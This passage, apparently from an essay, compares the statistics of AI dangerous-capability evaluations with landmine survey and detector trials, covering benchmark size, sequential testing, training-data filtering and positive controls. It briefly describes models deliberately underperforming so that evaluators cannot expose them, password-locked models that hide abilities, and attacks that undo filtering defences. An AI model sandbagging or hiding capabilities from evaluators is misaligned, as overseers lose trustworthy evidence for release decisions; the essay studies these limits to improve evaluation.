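In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks such as AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174. These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which depends on its propensities and safeguards. The same arithmetic applies to capability if each trial is an independent attempt at a task.

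The table gives the chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, that a model with a true rate of *p* produces a clean record in *n* trials, and the number of trials needed to bring this chance below 5%. All the figures agree with Kaur's.

| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
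| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A model that does the harmful thing once in 1,000 attempts is therefore more likely than not to get through a 520-prompt benchmark without doing it. A clean result on 299 prompts is enough to rule out a rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, and seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined are at least that large. The largest has 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones.

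The table also gives the detection probability used in Bayes' rule. If a dangerous model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, then 520 attempts have a detection probability of 100% − 59.4%, or about 41%. A clean record would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous from a prior of 10% to 6.2%.

All of this assumes the grader recognises every success. If the grader recognises only 80% of successes, the bound from 520 clean trials rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test for cases where an AI model does the grading. The evaluator measures the grader's errors on a small set of human-labelled answers, and the pass mark is stricter when the set is smaller. The method keeps the risk of wrongly certifying a model at a chosen level, such as 5%.

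### Discrimination

Kaur mostly compares two possible rates, an elevated one and an acceptable one half as high. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall to 7%. The clean run is strong evidence in the second case because a model with the 1% rate would have produced about five harmful outputs.

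Harmful outputs can be surprisingly weak evidence about which of the two rates is right. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful output in 520 prompts raises the odds of the elevated rate by about half. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate, since even a model with that rate would produce between two and three on average. But if the question is whether the model has the capability at all, Kaur notes that one reproduced success nearly settles it, apart from the chance of a false positive.

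The same formula covers other kinds of search. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

In a red-team campaign, skilled attackers spend days trying to get harmful help from a model. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If dangerous models give harmful help on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to reduce the odds as much.

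Now suppose that the campaign still succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but also against 85% of acceptable ones. It now fails almost as often against dangerous models (10%) as against acceptable ones (15%). Five failed campaigns of this kind provide less evidence that a model is acceptable than one of the earlier kind. If the two rates are equal, no number of campaigns provides any evidence. This is why a high attack success rate alone doesn't show that a test is good, and why Kaur thinks evaluators should improve discrimination, the gap between the two rates, before they add more prompts.

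Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, and real rates are hard to estimate. Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

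### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. The messages are not independent, because the expert's early misunderstanding of something can spoil all 100. Kaur requires an independent repeat to use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first trial.

Counting the messages separately would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. Counting the campaign as one trial gives a bound of 95%, which is useless, and five failed campaigns only lower it to 45%. Yet with the more favourable success rates above, the same five failures divide the odds of danger by more than 59,000. The two results are compatible because the likelihood ratio is calculated by assuming that the campaign would catch 90% of dangerous models, whereas the bound requires no assumption about how good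 the campaign is. Most of the apparent strength of the five failures therefore depends on whether anyone has measured that 90%.

Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Their authors often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

*n*(effective) = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

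Here *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and that evaluators should not use the smaller number in the exact formula for the bound. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from family to family. For this example it gives a bound of about 1.2%, twice the figure for independent prompts. If every prompt in a family always had the same result, the test would in effect have only 21 trials, and the bound would be about 13%.

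Published results often don't make clear what was counted. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model stated that four of 328 test prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would get a harmful reply. Across nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

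### Testing against a threshold

To claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to specify the success rate at which the capability would count as present. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above this threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too few times for such a rate to be plausible. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the capability is absent, the evaluator can reject the assumption after zero successes in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628.

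The larger tests are less likely to fail a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing a 299-attempt test that allows no successes. It has about a 97% chance of passing a 628-attempt test that allows up to two.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were statistically underpowered, with too few trials to support a conclusion at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. For example, if a policy treated one success in 1,000 attempts as dangerous, a model exactly at that threshold would fail every attempt in a 100-attempt test about 90% of the time.

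Running more trials can remedy this, but deciding to do so after seeing the results can undermine the test. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 attempts, sees one success, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it to 628. Each test length on its own has a 5% risk of passing a model whose true success rate is 1%. Extending the test until the model passes at one of these lengths raises that risk to about 9%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes the same temptation in robotics, where each trial takes up a physical robot.

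A sequential test avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops when the evidence is strong enough either way. Suppose the evaluator compares a dangerous rate of 1% with a harmless one of 0.1% and stops when the ratio reaches 20 to 1 either way. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, a small step towards "harmless". Each success multiplies it by 10 and cancels about 254 failures. A run without a success ends after 332 attempts. A model with the harmless rate needs a little over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the fixed test's 628.

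Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. These savings matter most for long agent tasks, where a single attempt may use millions of tokens. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend sequential testing for evaluations in general, because a benchmark of fixed size is too large for some purposes and too small for others.

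### Testing for many capabilities

Developers test for many dangerous capabilities at once, which raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and each test has an independent 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one false clearance is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten is allowed a 0.5% risk. At a threshold of 1%, each test then needs 528 clean attempts instead of 299.

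Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on Simes's method. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and holds the strongest to the Bonferroni standard, the second to a standard half as strict, and so on. This makes better use of the evidence when several results are strong, but it relies on assumptions about how the results are related. In its basic form, it shows only that the model is below the threshold for at least one capability, and further steps are needed to identify which.

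A developer who will release the model only if all ten tests are clean needs neither correction. If the model has even one of the capabilities, the developer will wrongly release it only if the test for that capability misses it, and the risk of that is still at most 5%. A correction matters when the developer acts on each result separately, for example by adding safeguards for biology but not for cyberattacks.

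*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a similar correction in its search for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. It draws about 700,000 samples from simulated use of GPT-5-series models. Under a rule fixed in advance, if no new kind appears ten or more times, the paper may conclude that none occurs at a rate above 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. A kind that occurred at exactly this rate would appear 20 times on average, and there is only about a 0.5% chance that it would appear fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The rule also assumes that the search never overlooks a kind that appears ten times, and drawing more samples cannot establish this.

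### The cost of being wrong

The usual 5% is only a convention. How much evidence a release needs should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a harmless one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds of danger are at most 1/*L*. If the prior odds are *O*₀, the test therefore has to produce a likelihood ratio no higher than

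τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀)

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1 to 100 to justify release. The search at the start of this section, with a prior of 10% and a detection probability of 90%, left odds of 1 to 90, which is slightly too high. If a wrong release were only 50 times as bad, those odds would be well below the limit of 1 to 50.

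Kaur uses the same rule to calculate how many prompts a benchmark needs. With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. To distinguish an elevated rate from one half as high, the evaluator then needs 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

For catastrophic harms, the cost ratio could be far higher. At a ratio of one million, a prior of 10% would require a detection probability above 99.999%, and no existing test of an AI model has been shown to be that reliable. Rarity causes a similar problem. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent prompts cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms this rare, Kaur argues, developers should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur does not say that biological or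 chemical misuse is this rare, since nobody has measured the rates.

### Capabilities that the procedure cannot bring out

The rate in all these formulas is the success rate under the evaluators' procedure. If a model could write a working attack only with a tool that the evaluators did not provide, its success rate in their test is zero. Ten thousand failures would then give a correct upper bound of 0.03% for the test, but that bound would not apply to an attacker who has the tool.

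Kaur makes this point by comparing a model that can produce a harmful output under some procedure with one that cannot under any. A clean benchmark result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two, whatever the benchmark's size. This is too pessimistic if there is good reason to think that the procedure used would have worked. But if there is a 20% chance that the procedure could never bring the capability out of a model that has it, a 10% prior probability that the model has the capability cannot fall below 2.2%, however many attempts fail. The 20% has to come from outside the test, because more attempts with the same procedure provide no information about it.

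The same limit applies to the choice of tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that a score of 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions is a good guide to performance on other questions from the same set, but that real situations do not come from such a set. Kaur compared benchmark prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is little evidence about misuse, since most users are not attackers and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

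Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that sets an upper limit on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. Bounds such as the rule of three account only for chance variation in the proxy scores, so they set that limit only if the elicitation and the proxy task are also sound.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) examines it for tasks that consist of telling things apart. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Trying harder to elicit the ability does not expose such a model, although a more perceptive evaluator might. A safety case that relies only on the model's behaviour must therefore assume that the model cooperates with the test.

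## Evidence from the history of the land or the model

When a search finds nothing, the probability that a danger remains depends partly on how probable it was beforehand, which the search itself cannot establish. Deminers estimate this prior probability from the history of the land: who fought there, what they left behind and what people have done on the ground since. AI developers also have records to draw on before anyone tests a model on a dangerous task. They know how much computation went into the model, what text it learned from, which models preceded it and how quickly those improved.

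### How surveyors cancel land

GICHD (2009) described land release as "evidence based rejection of suspicion". Surveyors can often reject a suspicion without touching the ground.

According to GICHD's *A Guide to Non-Technical Survey* (2019), a non-technical survey begins in an office, where the team collects earlier survey reports, maps, satellite images, accident reports and any minefield or bombing records. Sometimes the work ends there, because the database entry for the minefield is a duplicate or its coordinates are out at sea. Otherwise the team holds a village meeting and then views each suspected area from safe ground with people who know it. Back in the office, it weighs the findings and writes a report, which senior staff check before it goes to the authorities.

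If the villagers agree that there is no hazard, the team records this and asks their representatives to sign. Gray's (2014) *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series* adds that such land counts as "cancelled" only if somebody had previously recorded it as hazardous. The record still matters because it shows which land somebody has checked.

Whether an area counts as suspected or confirmed often depends on how well the team can vouch for the same kind of information:

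| Indirect evidence | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Minefield records that nobody has checked | Records that proved accurate in earlier operations |
| An accident somewhere in the area | An accident at a known spot |
| Second-hand reports from villagers or former soldiers | The account of a soldier who laid the mines |
| A former combat zone | Visible ordnance, fragments or craters |

Fear alone does not count as evidence. Gray reports that the 2013 revision of the international standards discourages surveyors from recording a suspected area without credible information. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), a technical note that GICHD compiled for the United Nations, suggests how a country might apply this. A villager's testimony could justify recording a suspected area if the team has it in writing, with a map, and two other witnesses sign in support.

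The rule is hard to apply because unused farmland counts as indirect evidence, but people may leave good land unused only because they are afraid of it. A surveyor therefore has to find out what started the fear. Informants may also have their own motives. GICHD warns that some landowners claim to have mines because they expect the land to be worth more after clearance. If an informant says that nobody dares use a road but it is covered in tyre tracks, the surveyor should rely on the tracks rather than the informant's account.

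To cancel an area that is already on the list, the team needs positive reasons. The technical note offers these sample criteria, which each national authority can adapt:

- Farmers have cultivated the land for three years to a depth of 10 cm, and at least two informants besides the landowner confirm it.
- People and vehicles have used the land moderately or heavily for several months.
- Builders have worked on the land for three months, to a depth of one metre, without an accident.

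Farming and building can uncover explosives by accident, so they serve as a kind of search. GICHD accepts an absence of evidence as grounds for cancellation only if the efforts made could reasonably have been expected to find any contamination present. Three years of ploughing probably meet this test for small mines near the surface, but not for a shell half a metre down. The team therefore has to establish what kind of ordnance to expect, how deep the farmer dug and exactly which part of the field the farmer used. If the farmer ploughed only half the field, the team may cancel that half and keep the overgrown half on the list.

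The two extra informants address a different weakness. The landowner knows the field best but also has the most to gain from the answer.

### What clearing everything cost

Early estimates of mined land were often far too high. Landmine Monitor (2005) reports that Mauritania claimed, with no known basis, that 230,000 square kilometres were mined, more than a fifth of its territory. In Cambodia, a 2004 evaluation suggested that about 460 square kilometres, just over a tenth of the total estimate, might need systematic clearance. Deminers still often cleared everything inside the first surveyors' boundaries.

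GICHD's *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004) tried to measure how much clearance was wasted. Less than 3% of the suspect land that deminers had cleared in 15 countries contained mines or other ordnance. GICHD's *A Guide to Land Release* (2011) gives the figure as 2% of 292 square kilometres.

The study counted each item of ordnance as one square metre of contaminated land, so a figure of 2% means one item for every 50 square metres. It doesn't mean that 98% of the work was unnecessary, because nobody could safely have skipped the other 49 square metres. If the study had counted each item as ten square metres, the same data would have given 20%.

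A better measure of waste is how often deminers clear a whole site and find nothing. GICHD's *Operational Efficiency in Mine Action* (2023) examined at least 4,000 sites where deminers had cleared 75% or more of the land released. They found no ordnance at 26% of these sites. The share ranged from 0% in Sri Lanka to 46% in Cambodia and Colombia, where mines are scattered and harder to locate from records.

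The 2004 study recommended machines as the fastest way to narrow down suspected areas. The 2011 guide used the same figure to argue more broadly that deminers should do more survey of every kind and keep full clearance as a last resort. Members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines had already discussed the problem of overestimated areas in 2007, and the first international standards on land release appeared in 2009. Cambodia's national authority, CMAA, requires operators to use whichever combination of survey and clearance is most efficient. In Angola, new surveys removed up to 90% of some recorded areas from the database, and from 2015 to 2019 clearance accounted for only 4% of the land released.

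But cancellation depends on records and memories, and both deteriorate. In Cambodia, armies fighting over the same bases laid mines several times in inconsistent patterns. GICHD notes that local informants have since aged or moved away, and that newcomers often don't know where the mines were. Elsewhere, surveyors have missed contamination because they failed to ask women, children or marginalised groups. Villagers' reports of no mines are good evidence only if the people who would know still live there and surveyors asked them.

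### Little training compute

For an AI model, the simplest historical argument is that it is too small to be dangerous. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵, about 440 times as many.

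O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a model of exactly this size on ordinary text. It scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the model's score alone is weak evidence of knowledge. On versions of the test without such shortcuts, the model still did better than similar models trained without the relevant texts, so even a model this small had learned some of the material.

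Low training compute is better evidence that a model lacks broad skills, such as carrying out a long attack unaided, than that it lacks knowledge of particular facts. It also doesn't rule out gains after the original training, because someone can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, give it better tools or let it use more tokens on each task.

### Comparison with a model already studied

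A developer may argue that a new model is no more capable than one that evaluators have already found to lack the capability. O'Brien and colleagues made a related argument for releasing their own models, noting that these were weaker than open-weight models that anyone could already download.

That comparison can support two conclusions. The first is that if the stronger model lacks a dangerous capability, the weaker one probably lacks it too. The second is that an attacker who already has the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. The second conclusion may hold even if both models are dangerous, so it cannot support an inability argument. It also depends on what attackers can obtain. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind closed ones, so the developer of an open model can usually find a stronger closed model to compare it with.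 But the closed model may have filters and monitoring that a downloaded model lacks.

For the first conclusion to hold, the new model must be no better at anything that matters to the harm, and general benchmarks cannot establish this. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on ordinary text and others on text without the dangerous material. All had similar scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but the filtered models knew substantially less about the biothreat topics. If an evaluator found that a filtered model lacked this knowledge, and the developer then submitted the unfiltered model, the evaluator could not tell from the general scores that anything had changed.

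The comparison therefore has to include tasks close to the dangerous capability, which requires some of the testing it was meant to avoid. The comparison also carries over any mistake in the original evaluation.

Small differences can also accumulate. If every release is 10% better than the last on some measure, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as good as the original, although no single step looked important. A developer should compare each new model with the last one that evaluators tested thoroughly, even if several releases lie between them.

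### Forecasts from earlier models

Developers can also plot the scores of earlier models against their training compute or release dates and extend the line to a new model. If the predicted score is far below the danger threshold, the capability is unlikely to be present. They can use the same line to estimate when the capability may arrive, since a capability that is unlikely in one model may be present in the next. Google DeepMind warned in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that revisions in the next few months could reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm.

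Capabilities can rise much faster than such a line suggests. If an attack has 20 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently, completes the whole attack in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, and at 95% it completes 36%. A developer who plotted only completed attacks would see almost nothing and then a sudden jump, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily, and would get earlier warning by scoring partial progress.

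Extrapolating a trend also assumes that the conditions of use stay the same. AISI raised one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks sixfold, or by about 2.6 doublings, just by allowing it 20 times as many tokens. If the horizon at a fixed token budget doubled every six months, a developer would have expected this gain to take more than 15 months, but a user who could pay for the extra tokens could have had it immediately.

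The pace of improvement may change too. A model three doublings below a threshold is 18 months away from it at one doubling every six months, but nine months away at one every three months. Forecasts therefore need a margin for faster progress as well as for random error in past scores.

### Removing the dangerous material from training data

A more direct historical argument is that the model was never trained on the information the capability requires. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

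They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the topic. A filter then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, and about 92% of documents passed without being flagged. In the "strong" version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the "weak" version, they also used a small text classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless, so they removed only 4.96% there. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they trained every model on the same total amount of text.

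Because shortcuts make it easy to score well on WMDP-Bio, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model assessed each answer separately, so it could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

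The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms, which took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences applied after the original training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text was enough to quickly undo one of those earlier defences, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same kind of training.

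This resistance matters for an inability argument because many safety methods only suppress knowledge, leaving it latent in the model. If the model never had the knowledge, a better elicitation method has less to find. The training record is therefore evidence about whether a better method would reveal the capability, a doubt that repeating the same test cannot reduce.

But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover.

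Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker with a search tool could exploit this, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the attacker could also read the search results without the model's help. How much the model adds would then depend on how well it explains and combines what it finds, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

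The researchers could block this route with circuit breaking, which is additional training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract. An attack that combined further training with supplied documents defeated all of the defences.

So filtering supports the claim that a model does not know certain facts, but not the claim that it cannot help someone who has them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training text, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic language. It may also work poorly for hacking, because a model can learn much of the necessary skill from ordinary programming material.

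Their models were also small, handled only text and were not trained as assistants. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter let through. Experiments at one model size cannot show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

### What the records are good for

Deminers can cancel land on its history alone because they can check how often such decisions are right. GICHD tells survey teams to compare their findings with the results of later searches to learn which informants and records to trust. AI developers have far fewer past cases, and each new generation of models differs from the last. Developers can still write down a forecast before each evaluation and compare it with the result. Without such a record, a developer has little basis for judging how much a reassuring history should lower the prior.

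A model's history may justify skipping an expensive evaluation if the model is small and has well-studied stronger relatives. For a frontier model, the history is more useful for deciding where to test. If the developer has filtered the training data, evaluators should give the model the missing documents and see what it does with them. If the previous model failed at one step of an attack, they should concentrate on that step. Deminers similarly start where the evidence of mines is strongest and redraw the boundaries as they learn more.

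The sample rule for ploughed land requires two informants besides the owner, whereas a developer is often the only witness to its model's history. Incident-free use could provide outside evidence, but only after the model is released. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. An outsider cannot lower the prior by much based on such a statement. O'Brien and colleagues published their own code and models, so other researchers can test whether the knowledge is missing.

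## Testing the search on targets known to be there

A search that finds no mines is evidence that a field is safe only if the same search finds mines when they are present. A metal detector with a dead battery will find nothing in any field. Deminers test their search by burying targets, called positive controls, and then looking for them. If a team finds 45 of 50 buried targets, its estimated detection probability is 90%. This estimate is needed to calculate, using Bayes' rule, the probability that a field is safe when a search finds nothing.

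That 90% applies to the mines, depths, soil and people in the trial. Trials of metal detectors show how much the figure can vary with each of these.

### How a blind trial works

*Humanitarian Mine Action* (2003), an agreement published by the European Committee for Standardization, sets out two kinds of test for metal detectors. In an open test, the operator knows where the target is, and testers measure the greatest depth at which the detector responds to it. In a blind test, the operator has to find the targets, and can miss one because it is too deep for the detector or because they sweep too quickly, leave a gap between sweeps or ignore a faint signal.

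For a blind test, the organisers clear a lane of metal and bury at least 28 targets in each type of soil, with at least seven identical ones at the same depth. They rake the surface to hide the digging. The targets include disarmed or simulated mines of the kinds found locally. At least three operators each search at least twice with each detector, marking every spot where they think there is metal. Marks close enough to a buried target count as detections, and all others count as false alarms.

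These minimum numbers are small. If an operator finds all seven identical mines at one depth, the 95% lower bound on the detection probability is only 65%. Three operators who each find all seven twice make 42 detections, which would raise the bound to 93% if the results were independent. But the same seven mines lie in the same holes each time, so the real bound is lower.

### Depth, soil and type of mine

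*Trial Design for Testing and Evaluation in Humanitarian Mine Clearance* (Gaal, 2007) reports four trials in Germany and Croatia that put the CEN agreement into practice. One of the hardest targets was the PMA-2, a small anti-personnel mine with little metal. In a July 2003 trial in bauxite soil, three of the four detector models found only about half of the PMA-2s at a depth of 7 cm. The fourth found fewer than half at every depth, even just below the surface. In a clay soil from another part of Croatia, however, the fourth detector performed about as well as the others, so a trial in that soil alone would not have revealed how poorly it performed in bauxite.

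Open tests, in which operators know where the target is, give better results than blind tests. In the 2005 open test, operators could detect a PMA-2 mine in the bauxite soil down to an average of 7 to 10 cm, depending on the detector. In the blind test, the detection rate for each of the four detectors fell to 50% at a shallower depth than its open-test average. Gaal therefore treats the open test as a measure of the best a detector can do.

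The PMN, another anti-personnel mine, is far easier to detect. Soldiers with no demining experience found nearly all the PMNs and equivalent targets down to 20 cm, even in sand mixed with magnetite, a magnetic mineral that interferes with detectors.

*Systematic Test & Evaluation of Metal Detectors* (Guelle and Lewis, 2006) reports a trial in Mozambique that varied all of these conditions together, comparing 12 detectors on 13 targets in seven soils. In the more difficult soils, detectors that could not adjust for the soil were unable to detect some targets even much nearer the surface than the 13 cm at which they had easily detected them in builders' sand. Detectors that could adjust still missed some of the smallest targets at the required depth. GICHD (2026) describes some improvised mines, which have plastic cases and simple pressure switches, as invisible to metal detectors, so the probability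 of detecting them is effectively zero.

A trial's overall detection rate also depends on how deep the organisers bury the targets. Gaal recommends including depths at which the detectors find only about half the targets, because good and bad detectors differ most there. Most real mines, however, lie near the surface. If a detector finds 95% of shallow mines and 50% of deep ones, it would find 72.5% in a trial with equal numbers of each, but 90.5% in a minefield where nine in ten mines are shallow. Readers can adjust a trial's overall rate to match a real minefield only if the trial reports its results by depth.

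### The same detector in different hands

GICHD's *UXO Lao Detection Trial Test Report* (2015) describes a trial in late 2014 in which teams in Laos searched for 150 buried pieces of a small cluster munition, most of which were half a BLU-26. The national standard required the teams to find half a BLU-26 at depths down to 25 cm. The organisers had also scattered more than 13,000 bits of scrap metal over the test areas. The table covers seven detection systems that their crews first checked on half a BLU-26 at a known position.

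| System | Found, down to 25 cm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minelab F3, large head | 84% | 3,333 |
| Vallon VMXC1 | 84% | 4,462 |
| Minelab F3, small head | 75% | 3,841 |
| Ebinger UPEX 740M, then a PIDD detector | 66% | 2,944 |
| Minelab CTX 3030 | 51% | 171 |
| Ebinger UPEX 740M, then a Vallon | 45% | 1,968 |
| Ebinger UPEX 740M with data logger | 16% | 1,842 |

Every crew had seen its equipment respond to the right kind of target, but one crew found only 16% of the targets. Three of the systems used the same main detector with different settings, follow-up tools and crews, and they found between 16% and 66%. GICHD suggests that the crew with the data logger lacked experience in data-logging mode, and that its method of recording positions was unsuited to small targets. Holding a detector over one known target would not reveal either problem, so a positive control has to go through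 the whole search, including the record-keeping.

A search fitted too closely to its control can miss other targets, as happened with the CTX 3030. The operators set the detector to respond to the metal signature of a BLU-26 and ignore steel fragments. This cut false alarms to a small fraction of the usual number, but the detector missed almost half of the targets. GICHD adds that these settings would also screen out bombs, rockets and mortars made almost entirely of steel, so a good score on BLU-26s would not show whether the detector could find those.

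Working conditions also matter. In Germany, Gaal's team repeated a trial with twice the training time and fewer searches a day. On the lanes and detectors common to both trials, the detection rate rose from 84% to 90%. In Croatia in 2005, the organisers limited deminers to two searches a day, made them wear protective equipment and had a section leader re-check part of each lane. Compared with 2003, one detector found more mines and another gave fewer false alarms.

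The first trial's design also made it hard to compare detectors in a single soil. In any one lane, the same two operators always used a given detector, so a weak operator could have made a good detector look bad. In the 2005 trial, every operator used every detector in both types of soil, which removed this bias.

### Dogs and their handlers

Organisers prepare test fields for mine detection dogs long in advance, because the dogs smell traces of explosive that take time to spread from the mine through the soil. A mine buried yesterday may be harder to smell than one that has lain there for decades, or easier to find because the ground still smells of the person who dug the hole. Organisers test the dog and handler together, because the handler directs the search and has to notice when the dog signals.

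An accreditation test decides whether a pair may work on suspected land, so its result is a pass or a fail. Suppose a pair must find all eight mines in a test field to pass. A pair with a 90% chance of detecting each mine would pass 43% of the time, and a pair with a 70% chance would pass 6% of the time. If the weaker pair were allowed ten attempts, it would have a 45% chance of passing at least once. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence if nobody records the failed attempts. Even a pass on the first attempt shows only, with 95% confidence, that the detection probability is above 69%.

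### Why trial rates differ from field rates

Gaal thinks deminers find a larger share of mines in real minefields than in his trials. The organisers deliberately buried many targets at difficult depths. The operators worked under time pressure, switched detectors often and had at most a day's training on each, whereas professional deminers usually get at least a week. The operators were also less alert because they knew a mistake could not kill them.

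In support, Gaal argues that if deminers missed as many mines in the field as in the trials, there would be many more accidents. This is some evidence that they miss fewer in the field, but little evidence of how many fewer, because a missed mine causes no accident until somebody sets it off. Gaal himself believes that no trial can show how many mines deminers miss.

Some experts had proposed running a trial in a fake minefield without telling the deminers it was fake. Gaal lists several reasons against it. Most of the mines would have to be shallow, as in reality, so the trial would need a very large area to produce useful statistics. Deminers often know the area and the local people, and would probably notice something odd. Worst of all, once they learned that the minefield was fake, they could never again be sure whether a minefield was real.

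Trials on contaminated land are more realistic, but testers can't control what is buried there. GICHD (2025) describes a detector trial in Ukraine that began with inert items and then moved to five live sites. At two sites with cluster munitions, the system rejected 80% and 85% of the harmless clutter. The testers could count the munitions the system found there, but they didn't know how many had been present.

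### Models with a locked capability

AI researchers can build a positive control by training a model to hide an ability it has unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators then try to bring out the ability without the password. The researchers can measure the model's full performance with the password, so they know how much ability is hidden.

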